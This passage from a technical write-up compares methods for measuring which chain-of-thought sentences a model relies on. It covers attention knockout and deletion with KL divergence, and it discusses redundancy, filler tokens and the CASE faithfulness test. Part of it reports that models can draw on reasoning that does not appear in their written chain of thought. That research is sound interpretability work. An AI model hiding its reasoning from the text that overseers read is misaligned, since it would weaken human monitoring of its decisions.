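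| Deletion, KL divergence | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Deletion, logarithm of KL divergence | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Attention shortcut, best version | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The shortcut reaches only 35 to 51 percent of AttriCoT's score, even with the best layer for each model. It combines three simplifications (one layer, old keys and values, and no later layers), so the result doesn't show which of them lowers the score.

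The table shows that the plain KL divergence works better than its logarithm in all four models, but it does not show that deletion beats a full attention knockout. The two KL rows represent *Thought Anchors*, but this version deletes passages from the text instead of masking them. The test also deletes text, which favours methods that do the same.

### What a change in token probabilities shows

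When blocking a sentence changes the predictions for a later one, the model was using the earlier sentence to make them. It may have used the sentence as a premise, or it may have copied a number, a symbol or a turn of phrase from it. In the example, the model announces that it will check its calculation and then writes the same products again. If blocking the first calculation makes the second much less probable, the model may be copying the old results instead of recalculating them, but the effect alone isn't enough to tell which.

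A small effect is ambiguous too, because a long text often states the same result several times. The decimal value 419,430 appears at the end of the first calculation, again in the next sentence and several times after that. *Thought Anchors* lists such cases, where any one of several earlier steps would be enough, among the problems it doesn't solve.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives an example of this redundancy in a model that reasons in six hidden vectors instead of words. Blocking the answer token from all six steps and the markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8 percent. But the second step alone was enough to recover 97 percent accuracy, the third 94 percent and the first 87 percent. Blocking only one of these three would probably have had little effect on accuracy.

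A token position can also contribute more to a model's answer than its text shows. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies filler tokens, which contain no readable reasoning but can improve a model's answers. On four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B, blocking attention from the final stretch of filler to everything before it changed accuracy by no more than 1 to 2 percent. The benefit doesn't depend on any single route that the researchers blocked.

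Attention knockout is limited as a test of whether an answer follows from the written reasoning. *CASE* (2026) blocks the answer tokens from attending to the instruction, so that the answer has to depend on the reasoning in between. Its proof takes the states at the reasoning positions as given. The model computed those states while it could still attend to the instruction, so they may contain parts of it that the written words leave out. Feeding the reasoning into the model again without the instruction could test whether the words are enough, because the model would have to compute the states from the text alone.
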